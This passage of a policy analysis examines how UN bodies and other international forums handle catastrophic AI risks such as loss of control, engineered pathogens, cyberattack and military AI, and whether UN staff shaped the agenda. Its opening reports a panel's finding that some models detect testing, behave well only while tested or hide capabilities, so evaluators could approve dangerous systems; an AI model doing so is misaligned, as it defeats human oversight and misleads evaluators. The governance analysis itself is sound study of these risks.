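But the Panel wrote directly about loss of control, which is the first of its nine points about agents. It said the risk grows as people give systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight can't manage it adequately. One reason is that some models can tell when someone is testing them. Such a model may behave well only during the test, or hide what it can do, so evaluators could approve a dangerous system. The Panel also described a feedback loop in which developers use AI to write their new code, reportedly 75 per cent of it. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would make loss of control more likely.

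That part of the report ends by calling for rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting, so that society doesn't build and deploy "systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". This is close to a policy recommendation, which the Panel isn't supposed to make. An official who wanted to tone down the report could have objected to that sentence on procedural grounds, but it stayed in the report.

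The Panel also gave more than a page to the ability of the newest AI models to find and exploit weaknesses in software. It reported that one model had found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security, and that developers had responded by restricting access to such models. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws first. The Panel pointed out that companies set their own limits on releasing models, with no outside verification.

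Engineered pathogens received much less space. The Panel listed their malicious use among seven areas where it couldn't yet draw confident conclusions. The Panel's own explanation, that the evidence was thin, is simpler than supposing that drafting assistants wanted to avoid such a frightening subject.

We can trace one limit on this part of the report to governments. The resolution barred military subjects but didn't explain how the ban applied to technology with both civilian and military uses, so the Panel had to decide. It kept the use of chemical and biological technologies by criminals and other private groups within its scope, but excluded uses that concern the military domain, citing the resolution. No comparable statement links any gap in the report to UN staff.

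Ressa gave another explanation for the report's moderate overall tone. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". When 40 scientists have to agree, she said, they move towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. Claims about future loss of control are among the most contested in the field, so we should expect a consensus report to give them less space than Bengio might have alone, whoever drafted it.

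### Passages that suit the UN

If staff did influence the text, their influence should be easiest to find where their own organisations stood to gain, and a few passages fit that description. The Panel wrote that developers, governments and scientists need a regular place to talk, and that a platform based at the UN was "one promising option". It included ITU's AI for Good summit in a list of existing venues. It also wrote that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, might help countries pool the resources needed to develop AI.

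Panel members could easily have written these passages themselves, since people who apply to serve on a UN panel probably think well of the UN. The Panel also named many venues outside the UN. The passages are brief and cautious, and they are weak evidence that staff shaped the report. They have little to do with catastrophic risk, except that a permanent meeting between AI developers and governments could be a useful place to discuss it.

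The Panel's plans for its thematic briefs matter more. It listed the environment, child safety, how well governance rules work, and uses of AI in space, quantum technology, law and financial markets as topics. The list omits loss of control and engineered pathogens, though the Panel stressed that it was incomplete. By November the Panel had started publishing briefs, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

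Several of these topics would be familiar to UNESCO and the human rights office, which supplied five of the nine rapporteurs. But Ressa told reporters that the idea of a brief on children came up in a big discussion among the Panel's own experts. Loss of control may be missing because the Panel already treated it as urgent in the main report, or because Bengio's other report covers it in more depth.

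### "Early warning" returns

Negotiators dropped "early warnings" and "capabilities" from the Panel's task while drafting resolution 79/325, but both terms came back after the vote. In the FAQ, UN staff call the Panel an early-warning system, engine or mechanism five times, once crediting the idea to the Secretary-General. They also describe its subject as AI's "capabilities, risks and impacts". In its report, the Panel similarly described its mandate as covering "the state, risks and capabilities of AI".

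This is the closest the Panel's first year came to slippage, the shift of policy towards the staff's own preferences. Governments considered an early-warning role for the Panel and left it out, but officials then described the Panel as though it had that role. The change also favours a focus on catastrophic risk, because early warning is most valuable when the danger is sudden and large.

But a web page can't change the Panel's mandate, and this one may not have changed anything else. The Panel can issue a brief whenever it thinks one is necessary, with or without the label. Staff might have a small influence by making an urgent brief look normal, which would make it harder for a government that disliked the brief to argue that the Panel had exceeded its mandate.

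We also can't be sure that staff were defying anyone. Governments may have dropped the phrase without objecting to the idea. Guterres may then have used it because it tells the public clearly what a scientific panel is for, and his staff may have copied him. An objection to the phrase from a member state when governments review the Compact would be better evidence that they meant to exclude the role.

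The ban on recommendations had a clearer effect. At the launch, a journalist from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel hadn't proposed an international body to examine new models before companies release them. Bengio replied that making recommendations wasn't the Panel's role. Ressa said recommendations would come in Geneva the following week, where governments would take part. Governments had created this division of labour by insisting on a "non-prescriptive" Panel. Within the UN's new arrangements, the warning about catastrophe could lead to action only if the Dialogue took it up.

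### How seven topics became four themes

Governments listed seven topics for the Dialogue in the resolution. The organisers grouped them into four themes, which the United Nations set out on the Dialogue's web page.

| Theme in Geneva | Topics from resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, open data and open models |
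| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems; compatibility of different governance approaches |
| Human rights | Respect for human rights; transparency, accountability and robust human oversight |

No topic mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control, so whoever grouped the topics into themes could not have removed those words. But the grouping affected where people could raise these risks. Loss of control is a failure of human oversight, and the grouping put oversight in the human rights theme, where the obvious question is whether a person can review a machine's decision about, for example, a welfare claim. Safety shared a theme with interoperability, which means making different countries' rules work together, and the theme's subtitle, "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", did not mention safety.

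Safety could naturally have been grouped with human oversight, and interoperability with transparency and accountability. This would have given loss of control an obvious place on the agenda without adding to the resolution's text.

The co-chairs, López and Tammsaar, whom the President of the General Assembly had appointed, were formally responsible for the grouping. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, reports that they had to deliberate carefully and politically over the themes to keep all member states on board. They also consulted widely. ITU describes six months of structured consultations from January 2026, and the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* shows that the introduction to the opening ceremony mentioned 1,600 written contributions.

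Secretariat staff normally prepare the papers for such consultations, so they may have suggested grouping safety with interoperability. The grouping would suit ITU, which makes technical standards, and ODET, which coordinates. It would also suit governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is, since they can discuss how to connect their rules without settling that question. Because it would suit both staff and diplomats, we can't infer from the grouping alone who chose it.

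The record of the February meeting on AI diplomacy lists "Trust, Safety, and Accountability" first among its priorities for the Dialogue. But "safety" covers everything from chatbots that give bad advice to the loss of control of powerful systems, so people who wanted safety to be prominent didn't necessarily want the Dialogue to discuss catastrophic risk.

### Two days in Geneva

Safety seems to have had at least as much time at the dialogue as capacity-building. The Panel presented its report in an hour-long plenary on the first morning, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The programme then set aside three hours for governments and others to speak under the title "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all through inclusive and interoperable approaches". In the afternoon, the sessions on opportunities and on AI divides ran at the same time, for two hours each,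 so a one-person delegation had to choose between them. The recording of the safety session, on the second day, lasts almost three hours.

UN officials had prominent places in the safety session. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a facilitator from the World Intellectual Property Organization opened it. The facilitator compared AI rules with electrical plugs, which differ between countries but work together through adapters, and mentioned the organisation's project on AI infrastructure. The next speakers were the session's two co-chairs, Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies, researchers and campaigners together. Gill then gave an introductory presentation.

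None of these four speakers mentioned catastrophic harm or loss of control by name. Gill spoke mostly about the problems caused by countries having different rules. He said companies can move to places with weak oversight, nobody may know who is responsible for a harm, small firms pay more to comply, and poorer states may have to follow rules made elsewhere. His main example of a remedy was connecting "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test AI products under a regulator's supervision, across borders. The moderator then began by asking the panellists which existing laws and standards could help countries' rules fit together.

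This session is the clearest example of officials framing a discussion of safety as a discussion of something else, in this case how to make national laws work together. The first speaker was an official from an agency that does that work, and spoke about it. But the frame was already in the session's title, and the outside speakers kept to it. Bogantes Zamora argued for shared definitions, comparable categories of risk and common reporting of incidents, and spoke at length about countries that lack the means to take part.

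Some of their proposals would also help against catastrophe. Bogantes Zamora wanted a way to identify AI agents, trace who had given them permission to act, and withdraw that permission. Gill noted that agents were becoming more autonomous and wanted regulators to find risks before companies release systems widely. Finlay called for precautionary action on "the most severe risks" and for outside verification of companies' claims. Finlay (2026) went further in September, placing AI's risks "at our front door" in the *Fortune* article *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*. The speeches took up only the opening of the session, and delegates then had more than two hours to raise other dangers.

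Other officials used stronger language. Just before the Dialogue, the UN's own news service ran an article by Kawamori (2026) headlined *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*. At the opening, Guterres told delegates that companies were deploying AI faster than anyone, including its builders, could keep up with. He called this an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent", according to the United Nations text of his speech. Finlay recalled that Guterres also stressed common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify them. By Gill's account, safety came first among the four things Guterres thought governments must get right.

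The head of the UN and its news service would hardly have acted this way if staff shared a wish to keep catastrophic risk quiet. For the launch of the Panel's report, the United Nations (2026) published comments from four people. Bengio warned that science can't guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm, Ressa wrote of risks "to our species", and Guterres urged leaders to act without delay. Gill instead wrote about divides, displaced workers and communities that depend on systems designed without them. His emphasis may reflect his interests, since developing countries hold most of the votes that will decide the future of his office's work, but it may just as easily reflect his convictions.

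### The co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September, two months after the meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). They identified four areas of emerging agreement, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reprints:

- AI has great promise for development if countries weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access.
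- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them needs investment and cooperation.
- Everyone must consider human rights, and in particular the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring different approaches together.

These areas follow the four themes quite closely. The themes on opportunities, divides and human rights each have a matching area of agreement. The fourth area, on cooperation, matches the theme on safety and interoperability but covers only interoperability. The words "safe", "safety" and "catastrophic" don't appear in any of the four areas, though capacity appears in two. The nearest wording is general references to "risks" and to "AI-related harms", with children as the example.

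CADE similarly describes the themes that recur across the whole summary, starting with the need to bridge AI divides. The Center on International Cooperation singled out the protection of children. The 18-page text may cover subjects that these short accounts leave out, and the four areas include only what people agreed on.

| Stage | Catastrophic harm and loss of control | Capacity and access |
|---|---|---|
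| Panel's report, 1 July | Explicit warnings about both; two of eight main findings cover loss of control | Three of eight main findings |
| Seven topics in the resolution | Neither named; "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and "robust human oversight" come closest | One topic on capacity gaps |
| Four themes | Neither named; safety and oversight in separate themes | A theme of its own |
| Programme, 6 and 7 July | One hour for the Panel's report; almost three hours for safety and interoperability | Two hours, at the same time as the theme on opportunities |
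| Opening of the safety session | Neither named; severe risks, agents and testing mentioned | A large part of Costa Rica's speech |
| Four areas of agreement | Neither named | Two of the four |

Staff could have affected this outcome by helping to write the summary, as well as by suggesting the themes. The UN Innovation Network lists ODET as the UN body for the document, which might mean that ODET's staff helped to write it or only that they uploaded it.

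### What governments asked for

The evidence here strongly supports the explanation that governments decide. In *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, three legal scholars examined governments' statements. They thought only one recurring theme could lead to real commitments, which was universal access to AI together with the ability to govern it. They found very little about a forum that could stop AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. If governments barely raised this themselves, staff influence isn't needed to explain why it is missing from the areas of agreement.

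Bengio had noticed similar priorities before the Dialogue. He and Ressa met the General Assembly on 19 June, and he told reporters that member states had asked many questions about the AI divide, the concentration of power and national independence in technology, and that these issues were clearly central for them. Staff may have briefed some smaller delegations, but they are very unlikely to have caused such widespread concern.

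Governments had also made development part of the Dialogue's purpose in the resolution, so a summary that began with catastrophe would have seemed off topic to many of them. The co-chairs came from two small countries, El Salvador and Estonia, and needed the trust of the largest bloc. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets the choice of these countries as an effort to shift the debate away from the Western countries that usually dominate it. Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, in 2023, so shifting the debate away from Western countries may also have shifted it away from catastrophic risk.

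But the summary does more than repeat what governments said. The legal scholars found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, a group of countries that promotes AI capacity-building, or the Group of 77 and China. The EU, Australia and Uruguay did mention human rights law, and the scholars concluded that the subject divides governments. The summary nevertheless listed it as one of the four areas of agreement. Governments can leave a subject out of a speech without opposing it, and nobody is against protecting children. But whoever wrote the summary was willing to record agreement on a subject that many speakers had left out, and could perhaps have done the same for safety.

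Human rights had advantages that safety lacked. They had most of a theme to themselves, active campaigners and a UN office with a mandate to defend them. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, a joint account of the meeting by five coalitions of civil society groups, stresses inequality and the uneven distribution of power over AI. Catastrophic risk had half a theme, and none of the four bodies in the Dialogue's joint secretariat had it as a main task. The division of labour among UN bodies may have mattered most here, because the subject could lose ground without any official acting against it if none had the job of defending it.

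### The same warning in other rooms

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, offers a rough comparison with the Dialogue because it has no permanent secretariat. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments at the 2026 summit in France made commitments on protecting children from AI, and that their other discussions centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing reports of incidents. Child protection was prominent there even though UN staff don't run the G7, which suggests that it stood out in Geneva because governments cared about it. Sharing reports of incidents would help against serious accidents, but it doesn't amount to a discussion of losing control of AI.

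Warnings of catastrophic risk were prominent when members of the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security on 23 September. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio named catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power and loss of control as three major threats. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said companies shouldn't build systems without strong evidence that people can monitor them and keep them safe. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

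Eleven weeks after the Dialogue, the same Panel co-chair, Bengio, spoke bluntly about catastrophe to governments at the UN Security Council. The Council has only 15 of the UN's 193 member states, and its purpose is security. Bengio could also make recommendations there, and he proposed a shared system for reporting AI incidents. This fits the view that governments choose the forum, and that their choice largely decides which subjects get attention.

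The Dialogue's timing complicates the comparison. The Center on International Cooperation noted at the end of September that the public argument over AI's dangers had sharpened in recent weeks. If the Dialogue had been held that month, it might have discussed catastrophic risk more openly, even with the same staff and themes.

In October, the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea to co-chair the next Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027. They can choose different themes. They also have to consult governments on "common understandings", and their predecessors warned that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". If the new co-chairs publish successive drafts, as the co-facilitators did in 2025, readers should be able to see whether the text mentions catastrophic risk and at what stage any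 mention is removed.

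## Which catastrophic AI risks does any international body have the job of handling?

No body in the Dialogue's joint secretariat has catastrophic risk as a main task. Other organisations have handled parts of it since governments banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993, long before AI could help anyone make such weapons. What these organisations can do about AI depends on the mandates governments gave them and on how many people they employ.

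### Biological and chemical weapons

AI can suggest designs for such weapons and explain laboratory steps to people who lack training. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues took a model built to find medicines and set it to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. They didn't make any of the molecules, which would have been harder than designing them.

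Among these risks, chemical weapons have the strongest international institution, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which is not part of the UN. It implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, including the provisions for verifying that members comply. It has about 500 staff and a budget of roughly €80 million a year, and in November 2025 its members adopted a programme and budget for 2026 and 2027 (OPCW, 2025). Its inspectors visit chemical plants, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared.

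The chemical weapons treaty also covers molecules that nobody has seen before, because it defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any substance made to poison people is illegal, whether or not it appears on a list, so a nerve agent designed by AI needs no new rule. But inspectors look for chemicals and equipment, and they have no right to examine an AI model. The OPCW's temporary working group of scientists on AI can tell governments about this gap but can't close it.

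Governments never created an organisation to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has only a support unit, which opened in 2007 with three officers in the Geneva branch of the UN disarmament office (UNODA), according to UN Geneva's *New Unit Created to Combat Biological Weapons* (2007). UNODA's web page *Implementation Support Unit* lists "administrative support to meetings agreed by the Review Conference" as the unit's first task. The unit also helps countries apply the treaty and exchange information about their laboratories.

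Governments added a fourth post to the support unit, but only until 2027. In the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the chair of the current talks proposed seven permanent posts. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five officials, so donors probably pay for at least one of them. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* (2020) that the treaty's yearly budget of $1.4 million was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Donors also fund particular projects, and the European Union has given more than €14 million, according to UNODA.

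Officials working on the treaty have spoken publicly about AI. In UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2025), Izumi Nakamitsu, who heads the disarmament office, listed AI among the advances transforming the life sciences "at an unprecedented pace". On 7 December 2026 Guterres told the treaty's working group that biological weapons "could bring a catastrophe from which the world might never recover" and that AI was making the means to develop them easier to get, as reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). But staff were drawing attention to a danger that at least one government already wanted to highlight. The disarmament office's paper came out of a conference that South Korea held jointly with the UN, and the South Korean foreign ministry's foreword is blunter about AI than Nakamitsu's.

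In 2001, governments abandoned an attempt to add inspections to the treaty. The working group has been trying to strengthen it since 2023. One of the group's main proposals is a permanent system of scientific advice, with a body open to all members and a smaller committee that writes reports. The system would only advise, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026). CBW Events reports that members' dues would pay for the committee's experts, and that dues and donations would pay for its temporary working groups. The chair's 2025 draft also included "early warning" of technologies that could be misused, but only as something each country might choose to do for itself. Governments had dropped that phrase from the Panel's task a few months earlier.

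The talks are a fairly clear case of governments making the decisions. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, covers the August 2026 session. The chair, a Brazilian ambassador, opened it by mentioning AI-designed viruses and warning that capabilities might advance faster than governance. Delegates then argued over trade sanctions, export controls, who might provide funding, and whether any future checks could be "legally-binding", which the United States questioned. Iran and Russia had objected most in recent sessions. By the end, staff calculated that delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, at least informally. But the group works by consensus, and any government can withdraw its agreement to any part until all of them accept the whole.

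Staff had a little room to influence these talks. During the August session, the support unit and UNIDIR held two events on scientific tools and the design of the advisory system while delegates were negotiating that system. The unit also brought 33 experts from developing countries to Geneva with money from the EU and five governments. Its staff have an interest in the result, because the draft cites the extra work to justify three new posts. But several diplomats wrote the sections on which the chair based his draft, and the chair decided what to put before delegates.

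Governments can also stop staff from doing routine work. The treaty's annual meeting in December 2025 was scheduled for three days, but delegates closed it on the first because they couldn't agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. The meeting's report records that WHO applied to attend as an observer, but doesn't record that it was admitted. The working group's last planned session began on 7 December 2026. If it fails, governments will have little to adopt at their review conference in 2027, and the next one isn't due until 2032. An Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference warned that "the whole process risks imploding". NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by staff of an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, says new arrangements will matter only if governments give them money, experts and political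 support.

### The question WHO could not ask

WHO has by far the largest budget of the bodies that could claim responsibility for biological risks, at $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, and it has roughly 7,000 staff after recent cuts. Its constitution sets the aim of "the highest possible level of health" for all peoples. It responds to outbreaks whether they are natural, accidental or deliberate, and in 2024 it updated its advice on laboratory security to account for AI. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that WHO's mandate covers the health effects of nuclear weapons but not the legality of their use.

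In May 1993 WHO's member states asked the International Court of Justice for its opinion on whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break its obligations under international law, "in view of the health and environmental effects". Doctors and peace campaigners had lobbied for the request. WHO's own legal counsel advised delegates that the question fell outside the organisation's normal work, but they voted to ask it by 73 to 40, with 10 abstentions.

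Under the UN Charter, a specialised agency can get an opinion from the Court only if it meets three conditions. The General Assembly must have authorised the agency to ask, the question must be a legal one, and it must arise within the scope of the agency's activities. The judges accepted that WHO met the first two. On the third, they agreed that WHO's constitution allowed it to study the health effects of nuclear weapons and help countries prepare for them. But a bomb causes the same burns and radiation sickness whether or not its use was lawful. WHO could do all its work without knowing whether the use was lawful, so the question fell outside its activities. On 8 July 1996 the Court refused by 11 votes to 3 to give the opinion.

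The judges based this on the "principle of speciality". A state has general powers, but an international organisation has only the powers its founders gave it and any others it needs to do its job. The judges added that the use of force and the regulation of weapons are the responsibility of the UN itself, not its specialised agencies. Christopher Weeramantry, one of the three dissenting judges, thought this view too narrow. He argued that no health service could cope after a nuclear war, so the only useful way to protect health was prevention, which included the law.

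The General Assembly had also asked the Court a very similar question, which the judges answered the same day. They held that using nuclear weapons would generally be against the law, but couldn't reach a definite conclusion about their use by a state whose survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that part of the opinion, and it passed on the president's casting vote. The Court was therefore willing to address the legality of nuclear weapons when the request came from a body entitled to make it.

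Under the Court's reasoning, WHO could study how a virus designed with AI would affect people, help countries detect it and treat patients, and advise laboratories. It probably couldn't rule on whether a company may lawfully release a model that designs viruses, or whether an army may use one. But governments very seldom take an agency's projects to court, so an agency can run a training course on almost any AI topic until its members object, as ITU's wide range of AI projects suggests. The legal limits therefore do little to stop agencies adding popular activities, but they make it much harder to have an agency make hard decisions about dangerous systems.

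### Large-scale cyberattack

Responsibility for a cyberattack depends on who the attacker is, which may not be known in the first hours. If a criminal gang used an AI system to shut down hospitals in a dozen countries, the matter would belong mainly to police forces and the UN crime office in Vienna. That office will support the cybercrime treaty that the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect. If a government carried out the same attack, the matter would belong to the UN talks on responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. Staff of the UN disarmament office support these talks, which became permanent in 2026.

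ITU has a claim to the technical side of cybersecurity. The World Summit on the Information Society put it in charge of follow-up work on "building confidence and security" in the use of digital technology, and it helps poorer countries set up national teams that respond to cyberattacks. By its own figures, it collects about CHF 113 million a year in members' dues. But in their general resolution on cybersecurity, governments told ITU to stay out of "national defence, national security, content and cybercrime", the areas a catastrophic attack would fall into.

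The three bodies' mandates partly overlap, but none of them can test an AI model's ability to find and exploit software flaws or ask a company to delay the model's release, which leaves companies to set their own limits.

### Military AI

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention, for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty has 128 member states and a small support unit, whose staff say they prepare the substance of meetings as well as the logistics (CCW Implementation Support Unit, 2025). On 21 November 2026, after a five-day conference in Geneva, governments failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They told a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and left open whether it would be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty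 mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

Magnus Løvold of Lex International, who plainly wanted a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a clear majority began the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". During Friday night, the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions had been removed.

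This is close to a textbook case of a consensus rule, which lets a government content with the present situation block any change. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, but the conference did not decide by vote, so they couldn't outvote Russia and the United States. Staff influence explains very little here. Guterres, the UN's most senior official, had spent years publicly calling for a binding treaty by 2026, and the conference did not agree to one. The Swiss diplomat who presided over it defended the result as a "significant step forward", and he may be right that nothing stronger was available.

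Besides autonomous weapons, armies use AI to choose targets for people to approve, to plan operations and possibly to warn of a nuclear attack. The UN General Assembly began passing resolutions on military AI in December 2024, and the UN's disarmament office collects governments' views on the subject. The office is small for the range of subjects it covers, and received about $15 million a year from the UN's regular budget before the recent cuts. Governments have also held summits on military AI outside the UN since 2023. About 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit in Spain endorsed its declaration, but the United States and China did not.

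### Loss of human control over AI systems

No UN body has a mandate to prevent loss of control over AI. The Panel has written about it most directly, but its job is to summarise research once a year. UNESCO called for human oversight in its ethics recommendation, but it has no inspection powers.

The European Union comes closest to having the job of handling catastrophic AI risks. Under its AI Act, companies that sell the most capable models in its 27 countries, including American companies, must assess and reduce what the law calls systemic risks. A code of practice that the European Commission approved in 2025 lists loss of control over AI among these risks, along with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. The Commission's AI Office has more than 125 staff, and the Commission has been able to fine companies under these rules since August 2026. But the EU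 can't regulate models that companies use only inside their own laboratories outside the EU, where loss of control might begin.

No legal barrier explains the absence of a UN body. The 1996 opinion contrasted specialised agencies, which have limited fields, with the UN itself, which has "powers of general scope". The General Assembly can therefore take up a danger that falls outside every agency's field, and could ask the Secretary-General to give the work to an existing office. ODET would be an obvious candidate. Governments have not used the Assembly to do this, and no office has publicly asked for the job.

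| Risk | Status | Bodies with a formal claim | Staff and money | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Covered | OPCW | About 500 staff; roughly €80 million a year | No right to examine AI models |
| Biological weapons | Shared | Biological weapons support unit, within the disarmament office; WHO | Four approved posts, seven proposed; $1.4 million a year for the treaty in 2020. WHO: about 7,000 staff, $4.2 billion over two years | Nobody checks compliance with the ban |
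| Large-scale cyberattack | Shared | ITU; UN crime office; UN talks on state behaviour | ITU: about 780 staff, CHF 113 million a year in dues | Nobody tests or limits AI models |
| Autonomous weapons | Covered by talks only | Expert group under the conventional weapons treaty | Small support unit | No binding rules; any member can block them |
| Other military AI | Shared, with little activity | General Assembly; disarmament office | About $15 million a year for all the office's subjects | No forum with the job of writing rules |
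| Loss of human control | Unclaimed at the UN | None; the EU regulates models sold in its market | Panel staff of 21 for all AI subjects; EU AI Office over 125 | Nobody has the job worldwide |

### Is a shared risk better off than an unclaimed one?

AI could make both biological weapons and loss of control much more dangerous, and governments are divided over both. There is a permanent, if tiny, staff for biological weapons, along with a yearly meeting and a draft text that includes a system for reviewing new technology. The UN has none of these for loss of control. A delegate who wants to discuss AI-designed viruses can go to an existing meeting and find officials who know the subject, while one worried about loss of control has to persuade other governments to make time for it elsewhere. Loss of control had no theme of its own at the first Dialogue.

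That is some evidence that a risk gets more attention when an international body has any claim to it. But governments banned biological weapons because they already feared them, so the fear may explain both the institution and the attention. There is also evidence against the idea, since the Panel gave much more space to loss of control, which no UN body has the job of handling, than to engineered pathogens, which several do. That is probably because the evidence on pathogens is thin, so we can infer little from it about what officials prefer.

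Governments can also use one body's claim to a subject as a reason to keep other bodies out of it. When governments kept the Panel and the Dialogue out of military matters, Russia's delegate argued that the talks on autonomous weapons were already dealing with the main questions. Fifteen months later, Russia refused to allow negotiations in those talks. A government that opposes rules may prefer a weak forum with a formal claim to the subject over no forum at all, because it can point to the weak forum whenever anyone suggests a stronger one. Governments have no such forum to point to on loss of control.

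The number of bodies seems to matter less than what they can do. The OPCW is a single body with inspectors, and it has the clearest record of practical results in the table. More bodies claim a role in biological weapons, but none checks compliance. Staff in The Hague have more influence than staff in Geneva because governments first gave them more to do. Chemical companies helped to design the chemical weapons inspections and supported them, while the United States rejected the inspection plan for biological weapons in 2001, partly to protect its companies' secrets and its defence research.

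The table has only six rows, and they differ in too many ways to separate the effect of sharing from the effect of the danger itself. Read cautiously, the table suggests that a formal claim regularly gets a risk onto an agenda and pays someone to think about it, but doesn't produce rules when a powerful government objects.

### Where governments go instead

The main international assessment of catastrophic AI risk is the *International AI Safety Report*, which is separate from the Panel. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments agreed to support a scientific report on the most advanced AI, and Britain asked Bengio to lead it. The first full report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each with contributions from about 100 experts. Some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body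 of mostly rich countries, nominated an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide on the content.

The secretariat of Bengio's report sits in Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and has a budget of more than £60 million a year. The secretariat's staff therefore work for an institution mainly concerned with severe risk. Engineered pathogens, cyberattack and loss of control are all central to the report, as one would expect if where the staff work affects what it covers. Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the UN Panel, so the chair can't explain the difference between them. The staff could explain it, but it could equally be due to governments, which asked for a report on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley and for one on opportunities, risks and impacts at the UN.

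A network of national institutes runs joint tests on AI models and compares testing methods. It began meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, and its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain coordinates the network, and China is not a member. In December 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". Some of the institutes can test models before release, which no UN body can do, but they depend on the companies' cooperation.

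The focus of the AI summits has shifted away from catastrophic risk. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, covered action and investment as well as risk, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its statement. The fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on AI's impact, particularly on development. The summits have no permanent secretariat, and each host government prepares its own summit.

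Catastrophic risk thus lost its place at the summits without UN officials or rival agencies playing any part, which is probably the best evidence against blaming them for its modest place at the Dialogue. As the guest list grew and the hosts changed, governments that cared more about access and investment had more say, as they do in New York. A permanent staff might have kept the subject on the agenda, as the desertification secretariat did with its own. Nobody can test that now, but it is a reasonable objection, because a series of meetings loses continuity when the organisers of one don't stay on for the next.

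In 2023 the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. Under the code, companies should look for chemical and biological risks, offensive cyber abilities and models that copy themselves, which are three of the four dangers in this section. The G7 has no secretariat to follow this up, so OECD staff designed a questionnaire for companies and publish the answers. Companies choose whether to reply, and nobody checks what they write.

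China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and China launched it a year later. Chinese officials have presented it mainly as a way to share technology and close gaps between rich and poor countries. It is too new to judge its staff or its attention to catastrophic risk. If it grows, it will compete with ITU to offer developing countries training and access.

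### Do these venues make UN staff less important?

There is a strong case that the important decisions about catastrophic AI risks are made outside the UN. The people who know most about dangerous AI abilities work at companies and national institutes, and the governments that could restrain those companies meet in small groups. The United States voted against the Panel's membership, but its officials still take part in the network of institutes. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed on limits for the most advanced systems, they would probably do so directly, and UN staff might not be told beforehand. On this view, it matters little whether a UN official puts loss of control under one theme or another, because the UN's discussions would not decide anything.

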